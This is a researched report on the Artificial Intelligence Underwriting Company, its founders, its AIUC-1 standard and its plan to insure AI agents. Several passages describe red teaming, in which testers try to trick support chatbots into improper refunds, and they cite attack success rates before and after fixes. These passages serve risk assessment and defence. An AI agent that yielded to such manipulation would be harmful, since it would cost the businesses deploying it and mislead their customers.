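# The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC): its founding, its founders and its 2025 launch

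## What AIUC is and how it began

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a San Francisco company that sets a standard for AI agents, tests agents against it and arranges insurance for the losses they cause. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as answering customers or writing code, with little human supervision. AIUC sells mainly to companies that build agents and want to sell them to large businesses. Those businesses can check an agent's certificate before they sign a contract and turn to an insurer if the agent goes wrong. Insurance Journal, a trade publication, reported at the public launch in July 2025 that AIUC offered liability cover to both AI vendors and their customers. AIUC still described its business in similar terms in an August 2026 job advertisement, which appears on ZipRecruiter's *17 Aiuc Jobs Hiring Near You*. There it writes, "We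 red-team, certify, and insure agents," and names ElevenLabs, Harvey and UiPath among the companies it works with.

Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, explained the need for such a business in *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), a video interview with the law firm Orrick. He said that AI companies now offer to do their customers' work, and that once they do, "there's a question of who's going to take the responsibility." A Canadian dispute over less than a thousand dollars illustrates this question and helps explain most of the terms used in AIUC's business.

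### The Air Canada chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which were reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's date. In fact, Air Canada did not accept applications after the trip, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page of the website that gave the correct rule.

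Moffatt bought a ticket out for $794.98 and a ticket back for $845.38 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November and then exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund, and Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. These facts come from the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

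Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on and loses money as a result. On 14 February 2024, Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, the tribunal's figure for the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what bereavement fares would have cost. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

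People who retell this case tend to make it sound more modern than it was. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job-seekers, opens its 2025 profile of AIUC with the Air Canada chatbot as an example of how unreliable today's models are, and dates the mistake to February 2024. The tribunal ruled that month, but the conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system it was using, so the decision does not establish whether a language model made up the rule or a person typed it into a script. The chatbot also wasn't much of an agent, since it only answered Moffatt's question. An agent might have paid out the refund as well.

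The ruling also carries limited legal weight because, as Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision. The magazine still concludes that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do.

### Who pays, and at what price

The decision mentions no outside supplier. If a software vendor had built the chatbot and Air Canada had paid to use it, which is the usual arrangement among AIUC's customers, Moffatt would probably still have won against the airline, because the wrong answer appeared on its website. If the vendor's contract promised to cover losses from wrong answers, the vendor would then owe Air Canada the money. If the contract excluded or capped such claims, as software contracts commonly do, the airline would bear some or all of the loss. Even a start-up that had promised to cover the full loss might not have enough money to pay it.

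Liability insurance is meant for this situation, since it pays when the insured party is responsible for harm to someone else. If the vendor had bought a policy that covered chatbot errors, it would have paid the deductible, an agreed first part of the loss, and its insurer would have paid the rest up to the policy's limit. An $812 claim would fall entirely within the deductible. But a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question, and ten thousand claims like Moffatt's would have cost about $6.5 million in damages alone.

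Before an insurer takes on such a risk, it has to decide whether to insure the chatbot, on what terms and at what price. Judging the risk and making those decisions is called underwriting, and the price of the policy is the premium. Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations a year, and one in ten thousand ends in an $800 claim. The insurer should expect 100 claims and $80,000 in losses a year. The premium has to cover those losses, the insurer's costs and a margin for bad years. If the vendor halves the error rate, the expected loss falls to $40,000 and the insurer can charge less.

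The weak point in this calculation is the "one in ten thousand". Car insurers can estimate accident rates from a long record of past accidents, but a new chatbot has no such record. Even if it had one, the next change of model or instructions could alter its error rate. So AIUC proposes to get its evidence by testing.

For its testing, the company uses a standard, which is a written list of requirements specific enough for an outsider to check. "The chatbot should be accurate" would be too vague. AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, requires an independent party to evaluate the agent for made-up answers at least every three months, which an outsider can check by looking at the date of the latest report. An audit is the independent check of whether a company or product meets a standard. It includes reading documents, such as the vendor's plan for handling an incident, and red teaming, which means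 deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses.

A red team working on an airline's chatbot might pose as bereaved passengers and ask Moffatt's question in fifty different ways. If the chatbot could issue refunds, the team would try to talk it into a refund that the airline's policy forbids. Why You Should Join describes a hypothetical case in which testers coax a full refund out of a customer-support chatbot, the vendor adds policy checks and human approval for large amounts, and AIUC repeats the test until the chatbot passes. The results then affect the price of the insurance. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Goldman (2025) reports that Kvist compared this to car insurance, where drivers get a better rate for having airbags and anti-lock brakes.

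Test records might have helped Air Canada in another way. The tribunal found against it partly because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. A company with regular test reports could cite them in its defence, although a tribunal might still find that it had not taken enough care.

Kvist likens AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a widely used scheme for reporting on a software vendor's security controls, which large customers often demand before they share data. Under both, a start-up pays for one audit and shows the result to every buyer, so that each buyer doesn't have to run its own investigation. AIUC wants to cover risks that SOC 2 normally leaves out. A SOC 2 auditor looks at matters such as who can get into customers' records, but doesn't normally check whether a chatbot's answers are true. A vendor could therefore have an excellent SOC 2 report and still supply a chatbot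 that misstates a refund rule.

According to the newsletter Why You Should Join, established insurers back AIUC's policies, collect the premiums and pay the claims, while AIUC earns commission from them. The newsletter compares AIUC to a managing general agent, a firm that designs, prices and sells policies for insurers that bear the risk.

### The legal entity and the founding year

"Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company" is a trading name. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a profile from a firm that sells data on private investments, gives the legal entity as Caliber Labs, PBC. The company's own trademark application of 30 March 2026, reproduced in part in TrademarkDir's *AIUC Trademark*, is better evidence. It lists Caliber Labs, PBC, of Market Street in San Francisco, as the owner of the name AIUC. TrademarkDir's *Caliber Labs, PBC* lists eight trademark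 applications from the company, all pending, including one in the class that covers insurance.

PBC stands for public benefit corporation, which here means a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public benefit. California uses the same term for a type of nonprofit, but AIUC has sold shares to investors, and nonprofits have no shares to sell. Many American start-ups incorporate in Delaware, where the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance three things: the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. They must also report to shareholders on that benefit at least every two years. The balancing duty is hard to enforce because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over it, not customers or the general public. Whether these rules bind Caliber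 Labs depends on where it incorporated, which neither Preqin nor TrademarkDir lists.

The sources that give a founding year for AIUC agree on 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a web page by Emergence, one of AIUC's investors, says the company was founded in 2024 and Emergence joined in 2025. Preqin also gives 2024, and Why You Should Join, writing in 2025, says AIUC was "founded late last year". Press coverage centres on 2025 because the company announced its plans that year. Goldman and Insurance Journal both describe it as coming out of "stealth", meaning a period of working without publicity, and neither gives a founding year.

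None of the three sources is strong evidence alone. As an investor, Emergence would normally have seen the company's incorporation papers before buying shares, but its page gives only a year. Preqin does not name a source for its date, and it places the company in West Sacramento, while the trademark filings place it in San Francisco. Why You Should Join is openly promotional and dates the public launch to August 2025 in one paragraph and July in another. All three may have relied on what the founders told them. Still, no source gives a different year, and 2024 is very probably right. Late 2024 is likely, though the evidence for it is weaker.

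"Founded" could refer to the company's legal formation or to when its founders began work, and these can be months apart. Preqin and Why You Should Join name only Kvist and Rajiv Dattani as founders, while the launch coverage adds a third, Brandon Wang. Wang may have joined after the company formed, which would explain the difference, though neither source says so.

The name "Caliber Labs" is also puzzling, because it doesn't suggest insurance. The trademark application lists 23 July 2025, the day of the public launch, as the first use of "AIUC" anywhere. The founders may have set up the company before deciding on its business, or they may have wanted an uninformative name while they worked in private. The company's date and state of formation, and the public benefit it has committed to, remain open questions. The certificate of incorporation would settle the first two and should also name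 the public benefit.

### Chronology to July 2025

- **2024, probably late in the year:** Kvist and Dattani found the company. The exact date and the state of incorporation are unknown.
- **June 2025:** Nat Friedman, formerly chief executive of the software platform GitHub, invests in AIUC's seed round, a young company's first substantial sale of shares. The month comes from Goldman; Preqin dates the round to July, when AIUC announced it.
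- **15 July 2025:** The founders publish an essay on how insurance, standards and audits could make AI safer.
- **22 July 2025:** AIUC releases AIUC-1.
- **23 July 2025:** AIUC launches publicly and announces the $15 million round in a press release, AIUC's *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* (2025).

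## The three founders and their earlier work

Before they launched AIUC in July 2025, its three founders had between them sold AI models, advised insurers, helped run a nonprofit that tests models and built a business that underwrote consumers. Kvist and Dattani have talked about their careers in several interviews and articles, but there is much less public information about Wang's.

### Rune Kvist

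Kvist studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* (Konrad, 2025) reports that he moved to the United States in 2022 to join Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. VentureBeat and Goldman both describe him as Anthropic's first product and go-to-market hire, and VentureBeat dates the job to early 2022. Go-to-market work means deciding whom to sell a product to and at what price, then finding the first buyers.

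Anthropic was about a year old and had nothing on general sale. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023. So Kvist probably spent most of his first year working out what a language model could do for a business, when few businesses had seen a convincing chatbot. That is an inference from the dates, because published accounts of his career give his job title but few details of his work.

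A heading in VentureBeat's article calls Kvist a "former Anthropic executive", which is more than the job description supports. An executive normally runs part of a company, and the first person in a commercial role may have nobody to manage. Konrad calls him "an early product hire". *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an opinion article by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes him in its biographical note as a "former Anthropic product lead", which is about the most senior title the evidence supports.

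Kvist ran another company between leaving Anthropic and starting AIUC, although the same heading gives the impression that he left one to start the other. Why You Should Join lists him as co-founder and president of Momentum, an AI start-up in the go-to-market business. Kvist told VentureBeat that building AI was exciting and would do a lot of good, but that what motivated him was how society would deal with "this technology that's washing over us." This explains why he started AIUC better than why he left Anthropic, since Momentum had no obvious connection with that question.

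Kvist's time at Anthropic probably helped him understand AIUC's customers. Like most of them, Anthropic in 2022 was a young AI company trying to sell to large, cautious businesses, so he would have heard those buyers' worries as a seller.

Kvist also sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale dangers from AI. Konrad calls him a founding board member and places him on the "safety-first" side of the AI debate. The Center is best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

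Kvist rejects the idea that people must choose between safety and speed. In *What Will You Build For*, an interview from the Cosmos Institute, whose venture fund backs AIUC, he argued that a serious accident could halt AI as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl halted nuclear power. His example of safety work that sped up progress was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed the technique partly to make models follow human wishes, and it also made ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

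His safety interests affected AIUC-1. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host had invested in AIUC, Kvist said that most of the standard had caused little disagreement, except for the part on harm to society at large, such as whether an agent could help someone carry out cyberattacks on a much greater scale. A bank buying a chatbot may not care much about that, but AIUC included it, arguing that one incident could set back the whole industry.

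### Kvist's influences

When Cosmos Institute asked about his philosophical influences, Kvist named Benjamin Franklin, for his fire insurance company, along with Friedrich Hayek and Florence Nightingale.

Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, argued in 1945 that prices carry information no planner could collect. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, even though few of them have heard of the mine. Kvist, who says regulation "freezes yesterday's knowledge into law", expects insurance to work in a similar way. If agents that can issue refunds start to cost insurers more, premiums for those agents rise, and vendors have a reason to restrict refunds long before a legislature considers the issue.

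Hayek's account of prices fits insurance premiums better than it fits AIUC-1. In his account, prices result from the separate decisions of many buyers and sellers, whereas one company writes the AIUC-1 standard after taking advice. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so it moves faster than a legislature, but it is still a central body deciding what everyone should do.

Nightingale collected figures on British soldiers' deaths in the Crimean War and drew diagrams showing that disease had killed far more of them than wounds had. Kvist credits her with making the causes of a problem clear enough to change institutions, and he hopes that tests and premiums can do the same for AI agents. Unlike Nightingale, who counted real deaths, AIUC has to rely heavily on failures that its own testers provoke.

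When asked to name an underrated thinker, Kvist chose Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who has proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. In the version she developed with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, a government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators, but can choose which. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government can withdraw the licence of any that fails.

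Kvist's summary keeps the competition and the government oversight but leaves out the licence and the obligation to buy. AIUC had neither at its launch. No government had licensed it, and vendors came to it because their customers wanted reassurance. Hadfield's licences are meant to stop private regulators from competing for business by being lenient. Kvist is aware of the danger, as he told Cosmos Institute that the credit-rating company Moody's had shown in 2008 how private governance can fail.

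He doesn't expect the market to cover everything. He described the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, as a blueprint for insuring risky technology. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the law makes reactor operators buy insurance and caps their liability at about $15 billion, and that the government pays for damage above the cap.

### Rajiv Dattani and METR

Dattani also studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, according to Why You Should Join. He became a partner in the London office of the consulting firm McKinsey. He advised insurers, asset managers and private-equity firms on strategy, mergers and reorganisations, according to his staff profile there. One of his projects was a strategic overhaul of a global insurer.

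Dattani advised the people who run insurance companies. People often shorten his role to "insurance partner", which is fair as long as nobody takes it to mean underwriter. The work would have taught him how an insurer decides whether to enter a new market, though not necessarily how to price a policy. AIUC needed to know how insurers make that decision because it wanted them to put their money behind an unfamiliar risk.

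He then became chief operating officer of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how much AI systems can do without human help, especially where that ability could become dangerous. According to METR's staff directory, he is in charge of operations and of relations with funders, AI labs and other evaluators. METR's researchers designed and ran the tests.

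METR's undated page refers to the "AI Security Institute", a name that the British government's testing body took in February 2025. METR therefore still listed Dattani as its chief operating officer after the likely founding of AIUC in late 2024. He may have held both jobs for a few months, or METR may have updated the wording on the page without checking whether he was still there. He later joined METR's board, according to the note to the article by Trout and colleagues.

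METR reports its test results in human working time. It gives an AI agent a computer, some tools and a set of tasks, many of them in programming and machine learning. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, often by timing people as they do it. Agents usually succeed at tasks that take a person a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. In March 2025 METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a little under an hour, and found that the best models' horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

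METR was particularly interested in whether models could do AI research. In a summary of a podcast interview by The Pedowitz Group, a marketing firm, Dattani says that a model that can do tasks that take people 10, 20 or 40 hours might help to train its own successor, with people less and less involved. In November 2024 METR published a comparison of human experts and agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models on seven machine-learning research problems. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when given two hours per problem, but the experts scored slightly higher when given eight.

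The Pedowitz Group's summary misspells METR as "Meter" and dates a car insurer's rewards for drivers with airbags to the 1950s, about two decades before carmakers sold any. It also wrongly describes Dattani as having sat "in the chair deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release". OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and made the release decisions themselves.

Dattani could bring experience from METR of judging a system before it caused any losses. He told The Cognitive Revolution that insurers could take the results of red teaming, both how often an agent fails and how badly, and put them "straight into a pricing model". But METR tests for the hardest tasks a model can do, while an insurer covering an airline's chatbot needs to know how often it will get an easy thing wrong and what each mistake will cost. A model could have a time horizon of many hours and still misquote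 a refund rule once in every thousand conversations. AIUC would need new tests for such mistakes, and some way to use failures under deliberate attack to estimate failures with ordinary customers.

### Brandon Wang

Wang is AIUC's chief technology officer. Goldman describes him as a Thiel Fellow who previously founded a consumer underwriting business, and Gallin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round*, uses almost the same words. VentureBeat refers to "businesses" in the plural. None of them names a company or gives a date. Brandon Wang is a common name, so without a company name it would be easy to confuse his career with someone else's.

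Even the type of business is uncertain. Consumer underwriting can mean deciding whether to insure individuals or whether to lend to them. Either way, software often makes thousands of these decisions a day. A chief technology officer who had built such software would be useful to AIUC, though the data would be very different. A consumer lender can check its estimates against the repayment records of thousands of loans, while AIUC started with a small number of agents, each built differently, and hardly any claims.

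The investor Peter Thiel's foundation set up the Thiel Fellowship in 2011 to pay talented young people to start companies instead of going to college. In 2020, fellows received $100,000 over two years and mentoring from the foundation's network of founders, investors and scientists (Thiel Foundation, 2020). The grant had risen to $250,000 by 2026 (Chowdhry, *Thiel Foundation*, 2026). The launch coverage doesn't give the year of Wang's fellowship, so it's unclear how large his grant was. The fellowship is evidence that the foundation's selectors thought he was promising, but not much evidence of how much he knew about insurance or AI safety.

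Wang's views are also hard to find. Kvist and Dattani gave the interview to The Cognitive Revolution and wrote the opinion article with Trout, and Wang took part in neither.

### The division of work and the missing skills

The launch coverage gives Kvist and Wang titles but calls Dattani only a co-founder. The Cognitive Revolution interview gives a better idea of how Kvist and Dattani shared the work. Kvist made the general case for the company and described how it had written AIUC-1. When the host asked how insurance, standards and audits would reinforce one another, Kvist passed the question to Dattani, who also took the first question on pricing. Wang's title suggests that he looked after the technology.

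Gallin credits the founders with extensive experience in insurance and with technical testing experience from Lloyd's, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety. This description is hard to reconcile with the biographies in the same article. They list no job for any of the three at Lloyd's, the London market where groups of insurers share large or unusual risks. Kvist's work at Anthropic was commercial, and a seat on the board of the Center for AI Safety isn't testing experience. The founders' strongest connection with testing was Dattani's time at METR, which Gallin leaves out of the list.

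No founder's published biography includes a career in computer security, law or auditing, all fields that a standard for AI agents needs. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that AIUC had met more than 500 people at businesses that use AI, including heads of security and chief lawyers in banking and health care, to find out what worried them. VentureBeat lists the accounting firm PwC, the law firm Orrick and academics from Stanford and MIT as partners in developing and checking the company's standards. John Bautista, an Orrick partner who helped create AIUC-1, told Goldman that legal ambiguities were holding up the adoption of AI. AIUC also hired Cristian Trout as a consultant for policy research.

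AIUC would have learned from these conversations what buyers feared, but a head of security can explain why a data leak would be a disaster without knowing how likely one is. To turn test results into a premium, AIUC also needed people who could estimate losses, and insurers who trusted those estimates enough to risk their own money.

A year later, AIUC still emphasized the same kinds of experience. In *Founder's Office* (2026), a job advertisement from August, the company writes that its team comes from Anthropic, McKinsey, METR, Palantir and Amazon. Kvist and Dattani used to work at the first three, and none of the five is an insurer.

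## The gap the founders saw and how they proposed to fill it

According to Konrad, Kvist wanted to work out what would make buyers trust an AI agent more and who pays when something goes wrong. The founders thought that buyers, vendors, insurers and governments all lacked good answers to either question in 2025.

### Buyers, vendors, insurers and governments

Eight days before the launch, Kvist, Dattani and Wang published an essay, "Underwriting Superintelligence", arguing that businesses must adopt AI agents to stay competitive, but that those that hurry may leak customers' data or end up in the news, as Air Canada did. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that someone always underwrites the risk, even without insurance. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI system, for example, makes its own guess at the cost of failure. It sends the vendor a long list of questions, and sometimes doesn't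 buy because the answers leave too much doubt.

Kvist said that vendors who publish accounts of their own security are grading their own homework. He thought a financial guarantee was better, as long as the vendor could afford to honour it. In their opinion article, Trout and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which promised in late 2023 to protect customers from copyright claims over its AI tools. OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months. A start-up with little money needs an insurer to back such a promise.

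A start-up that builds on another company's model also can't pass most losses on to that company. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual-property claims, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A start-up that had paid OpenAI $200,000 over that period could recover at most $200,000, even if a faulty answer cost its own customers $5 million.

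Insurers had policies that might cover such a loss but didn't mention AI. Dattani compared this to the early days of computer-security insurance, when insurers and customers spent years suing each other over what old policies covered. Insurers also had few claims to learn from. Citing a study by the accounting firm EY, Dattani said large businesses were suffering AI losses of around a million dollars and smaller ones thousands or tens of thousands. Many absorbed the cost themselves, so their insurers never heard about it.

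The founders consider major government regulation too slow and think the people who write it know too little about the technology. Voluntary commitments are faster, but a company can drop them when they become expensive. Dattani presented insurance as a middle way, since an insurer wants its customers to grow but has to pay when they are careless.

### What insurers have done since

The founders were broadly right about insurers, though some already offered AI cover. The German reinsurer Munich Re had insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and AXA XL added cover for companies developing or deploying their own generative models in October 2024. But most insurers knew little about their customers' use of AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London market and found that their answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data in most cases",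 as CSIS reports.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is "silent", meaning that older policies may cover the losses without mentioning AI and that insurers haven't charged for the risk. Kvist and Dattani co-wrote the paper, and AIUC benefits if insurers take its warning seriously. Some industry figures consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. CSIS repeats the 90% figure but takes it from the same paper, so it is not a second source. Insurers don't collect the data, so it's hard to see how anyone could measure the share precisely, and it is much safer to say that most of the exposure is silent than to give a number.

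The evidence on exclusions is stronger. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Approval allows an insurer to exclude AI but does not show that it has done so. AIG, for example, obtained the right to exclude AI and said it had no current plans to use it.

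Kvist had predicted in November 2025 that insurers would split AI off from their ordinary policies, as they had done with computer security. The exclusions are the first half of that process. They also widen the gap for buyers, because a policy that excludes AI won't pay for losses that a policy that doesn't mention AI might have covered.

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries about generative AI. More than 90% saw a need for dedicated cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it, though their answers didn't commit them to buying it. The association also found that generative AI failed three of the industry's nine usual tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. CSIS gives two different lists of the three, but both include the largest possible loss and the insurer's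 inability to see what its customer is doing. AIUC's audits address the second problem much more directly than the first.

### The Incentive Flywheel

The founders call their solution the Incentive Flywheel, a cycle in which insurance, standards and audits reinforce one another. Suppose a start-up wants to sell a customer-support agent to a bank, and the bank asks for proof of insurance. The insurer will have to pay if the agent leaks account details, so it needs to tell careful vendors from careless ones. A standard lists good practices, and an auditor checks whether the start-up follows them, since it could falsely claim to.

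If the audit finds a weakness, the start-up pays a higher premium or gets no cover until it fixes the problem. Once it does, it gets cheaper insurance and can win the bank's business. The insurer can spend some of its premium income on better tests, and any claims help guide changes to the standard. Dattani argued that this should keep the standard about as strict as it needs to be, because vendors won't buy insurance with pointless requirements and an insurer with lax ones will pay too many claims.

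The cycle starts only if someone wants insurance. If the bank doesn't ask for it and no court is likely to hold the start-up liable, the start-up can ignore the insurer and its standard. Clear liability law therefore matters a great deal to a scheme that its founders present as an alternative to slow regulation.

In the essay, the founders propose 25 actions across three layers of the AI industry: agents, foundation models and data centres. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, on which most agents run. The founders cite forecasts that by 2030 businesses will spend $500 billion a year on AI and that data centres will need $5 trillion of investment. They propose that private markets price and cover at least the first $10 billion of losses from a catastrophe, with a government backstop for losses beyond that.

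AIUC began with agents because their vendors are often small and make specific promises. Kvist said that a general chatbot's maker offers a helpful tool that may be wrong, whereas a customer-support vendor promises to resolve a certain share of a client's tickets. Dattani suggested that, for foundation models, auditors could check whether developers carry out the safety tests in their own policies. He also described a conversation with the head of a large technology company's audit and risk committee, who wanted insurance against data-centre failures and attacks. AIUC-1 doesn't cover data centres, so AIUC would have to write another standard for them.

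Kvist described rising tiers of risk, from those costing millions or tens of millions of dollars, through hundreds of millions and low billions, to tens of billions. The insurance available was near the bottom of this range. OpenAI had reportedly secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025, and specialist AI policies in 2026 covered at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. The founders' $10 billion layer is more than thirty times OpenAI's reported cover.

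### Using tests in place of a loss record

Insurers need to be able to price the risk of AI agents with confidence. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that red teaming creates "a massive pool of synthetic data" on how an agent will behave. Insurers already know roughly what a data leak or a lawsuit costs, so they can combine those costs with the failure rates from tests to set a price.

Kvist said that AIUC's first round of tests sometimes finds that up to 25% of certain kinds of attack succeed, and that the failure rate often drops by 90% after the vendor adds safeguards. In the following example, every number except his two percentages is invented. An online shop's agent handles 200,000 ordinary refund requests a year and 1,000 attempts to trick it into an improper refund. Each mistake costs $80. Expected loss is the failure rate times the number of interactions times the cost per failure.

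| Invented example | Failure rate | Interactions a year | Cost per failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, before the fix | 25% | 1,000 | $80 | $20,000 |
| Attacks, after the fix | 2.5% | 1,000 | $80 | $2,000 |
| Ordinary requests, before and after | 0.1% | 200,000 | $80 | $16,000 |

The total expected loss falls from $36,000 to $18,000. A 90% improvement against attacks only halves it because the fix does nothing about ordinary mistakes. If the insurer wants 20% of the premium as profit and ignores other costs, it would charge $45,000 before the fix and $22,500 after it.

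The red team can estimate the 25% success rate of attacks, but not whether there will be 1,000 attempts or many more. If a successful trick spreads online and 50,000 people try it, the expected loss from attacks is $100,000 even for the repaired agent. An insurer that applied the 25% rate to ordinary requests would overestimate the losses from them, expecting $4 million.

AIUC's later work accounts for this more than Dattani did in the interview. In their 2026 report, Trout and colleagues use red teaming mainly to find how severe a failure could be, and separate tests under normal conditions to estimate how often failures happen. They then multiply severity, probability and amount of use, and adjust the result for the agent's design, the customer's industry and the risk of failures affecting many customers at once. They consider the last adjustment the most uncertain.

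Kvist gave no sample size for his 90% figure, and it covers only the attacks AIUC tried. The podcast's host brought up research in which human attackers got past every defence once they could adapt to it, and Kvist agreed that there was no clear point at which to stop testing. AIUC's quarterly tests help keep the estimate current, but the insurer still has to guess how inventive real attackers will be.

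### The historical precedents

The founders rely heavily on history to argue that their plan can work. They start with the Philadelphia Contributionship, the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin helped to found in 1752. It inspected houses and charged more for dangerous ones. In 1781 it stopped insuring houses with trees in front because the trees got in firefighters' way, and three years later a rival opened that would cover such houses for a higher premium. Insurers had noticed a risk, and owners who wanted to take it could pay extra, which is close to what Kvist hopes for in AI.

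The Contributionship wasn't the first American fire insurer. Charleston had one in 1735, but a great fire ruined it in 1740 because so many of its customers' houses burned at once. The Contributionship was a mutual, so its policyholders owned it and shared its losses, whereas AIUC belongs to its founders and investors, and other companies pay the claims.

Underwriters Laboratories is the closest precedent for AIUC. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and its mark became a common requirement for selling such equipment in the United States. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that this arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn. An AI agent's mistakes may harm both the business that bought it and strangers who had no say in the purchase.

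The car example is weaker than the founders suggest. Insurers established the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and Trout and colleagues credit its crash ratings and its lobbying for airbags with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. Most of that fall came before the institute existed. American road deaths dropped from about 24 per 100 million miles in the early 1920s to about 5 in 1960, and then to 1.5 in 2000. The institute's crash-test ratings, which began in 1995, also came after seat-belt mandates. The federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, and New York required people to wear them from 1984. The federal government had also been publishing its own crash-test ratings since the late 1970s.

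There is better evidence for the smaller claim that insurers helped make cars safer, alongside regulators and often after them. The risk of serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and Trout, Koyejo and their co-authors attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the institute's ratings prompted.

The founders wrongly claim in the essay that private insurance paid for the whole cleanup of Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, and the plant's property insurance paid $300 million. The owner's customers, other utilities, and the state and federal governments covered most of the rest. Private insurers did pay the public's claims, which came to about $71 million with legal costs, so the founders may have confused the two. AIUC came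 closer to the facts in its 2026 report, where it wrote that the accident showed operators how many of their own losses they hadn't insured.

The aftermath supports the founders' argument better than the cleanup does. Operators formed a mutual insurer and an inspection body, and serious incidents became much rarer. Trout (2026) adds in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report gave an estimate of once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate was much closer, although there have been too few accidents to test it precisely.

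### Conflicts of interest

The host of The Cognitive Revolution asked the founders about credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and an agency that gave bad ratings could lose business to a more generous rival. AI vendors choose and pay AIUC in the same way. Kvist accepted a price range of five to six figures a year for certification.

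Kvist replied that Moody's had only its reputation at stake, whereas AIUC would have money at stake. Dattani explained in November 2025 that AIUC planned to "become a managing general agent", which insurers would pay according to the profit on the policies it arranged. If claims were high, AIUC would earn little or nothing, and Kvist added that insurers would stop working with it.

This is an advantage over Moody's, but only when customers buy insurance. Dattani expects almost every valuable use of AI to need independent testing, while many lower-risk uses may not need insurance. If a vendor buys only the certificate, AIUC collects its fee and bears none of the later losses, just as Moody's did. Even when a vendor buys a policy, AIUC risks only its commission, because the insurer provides the capital. If large claims come once in ten years, a lenient managing general agent can profit for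 nine years before they arrive.

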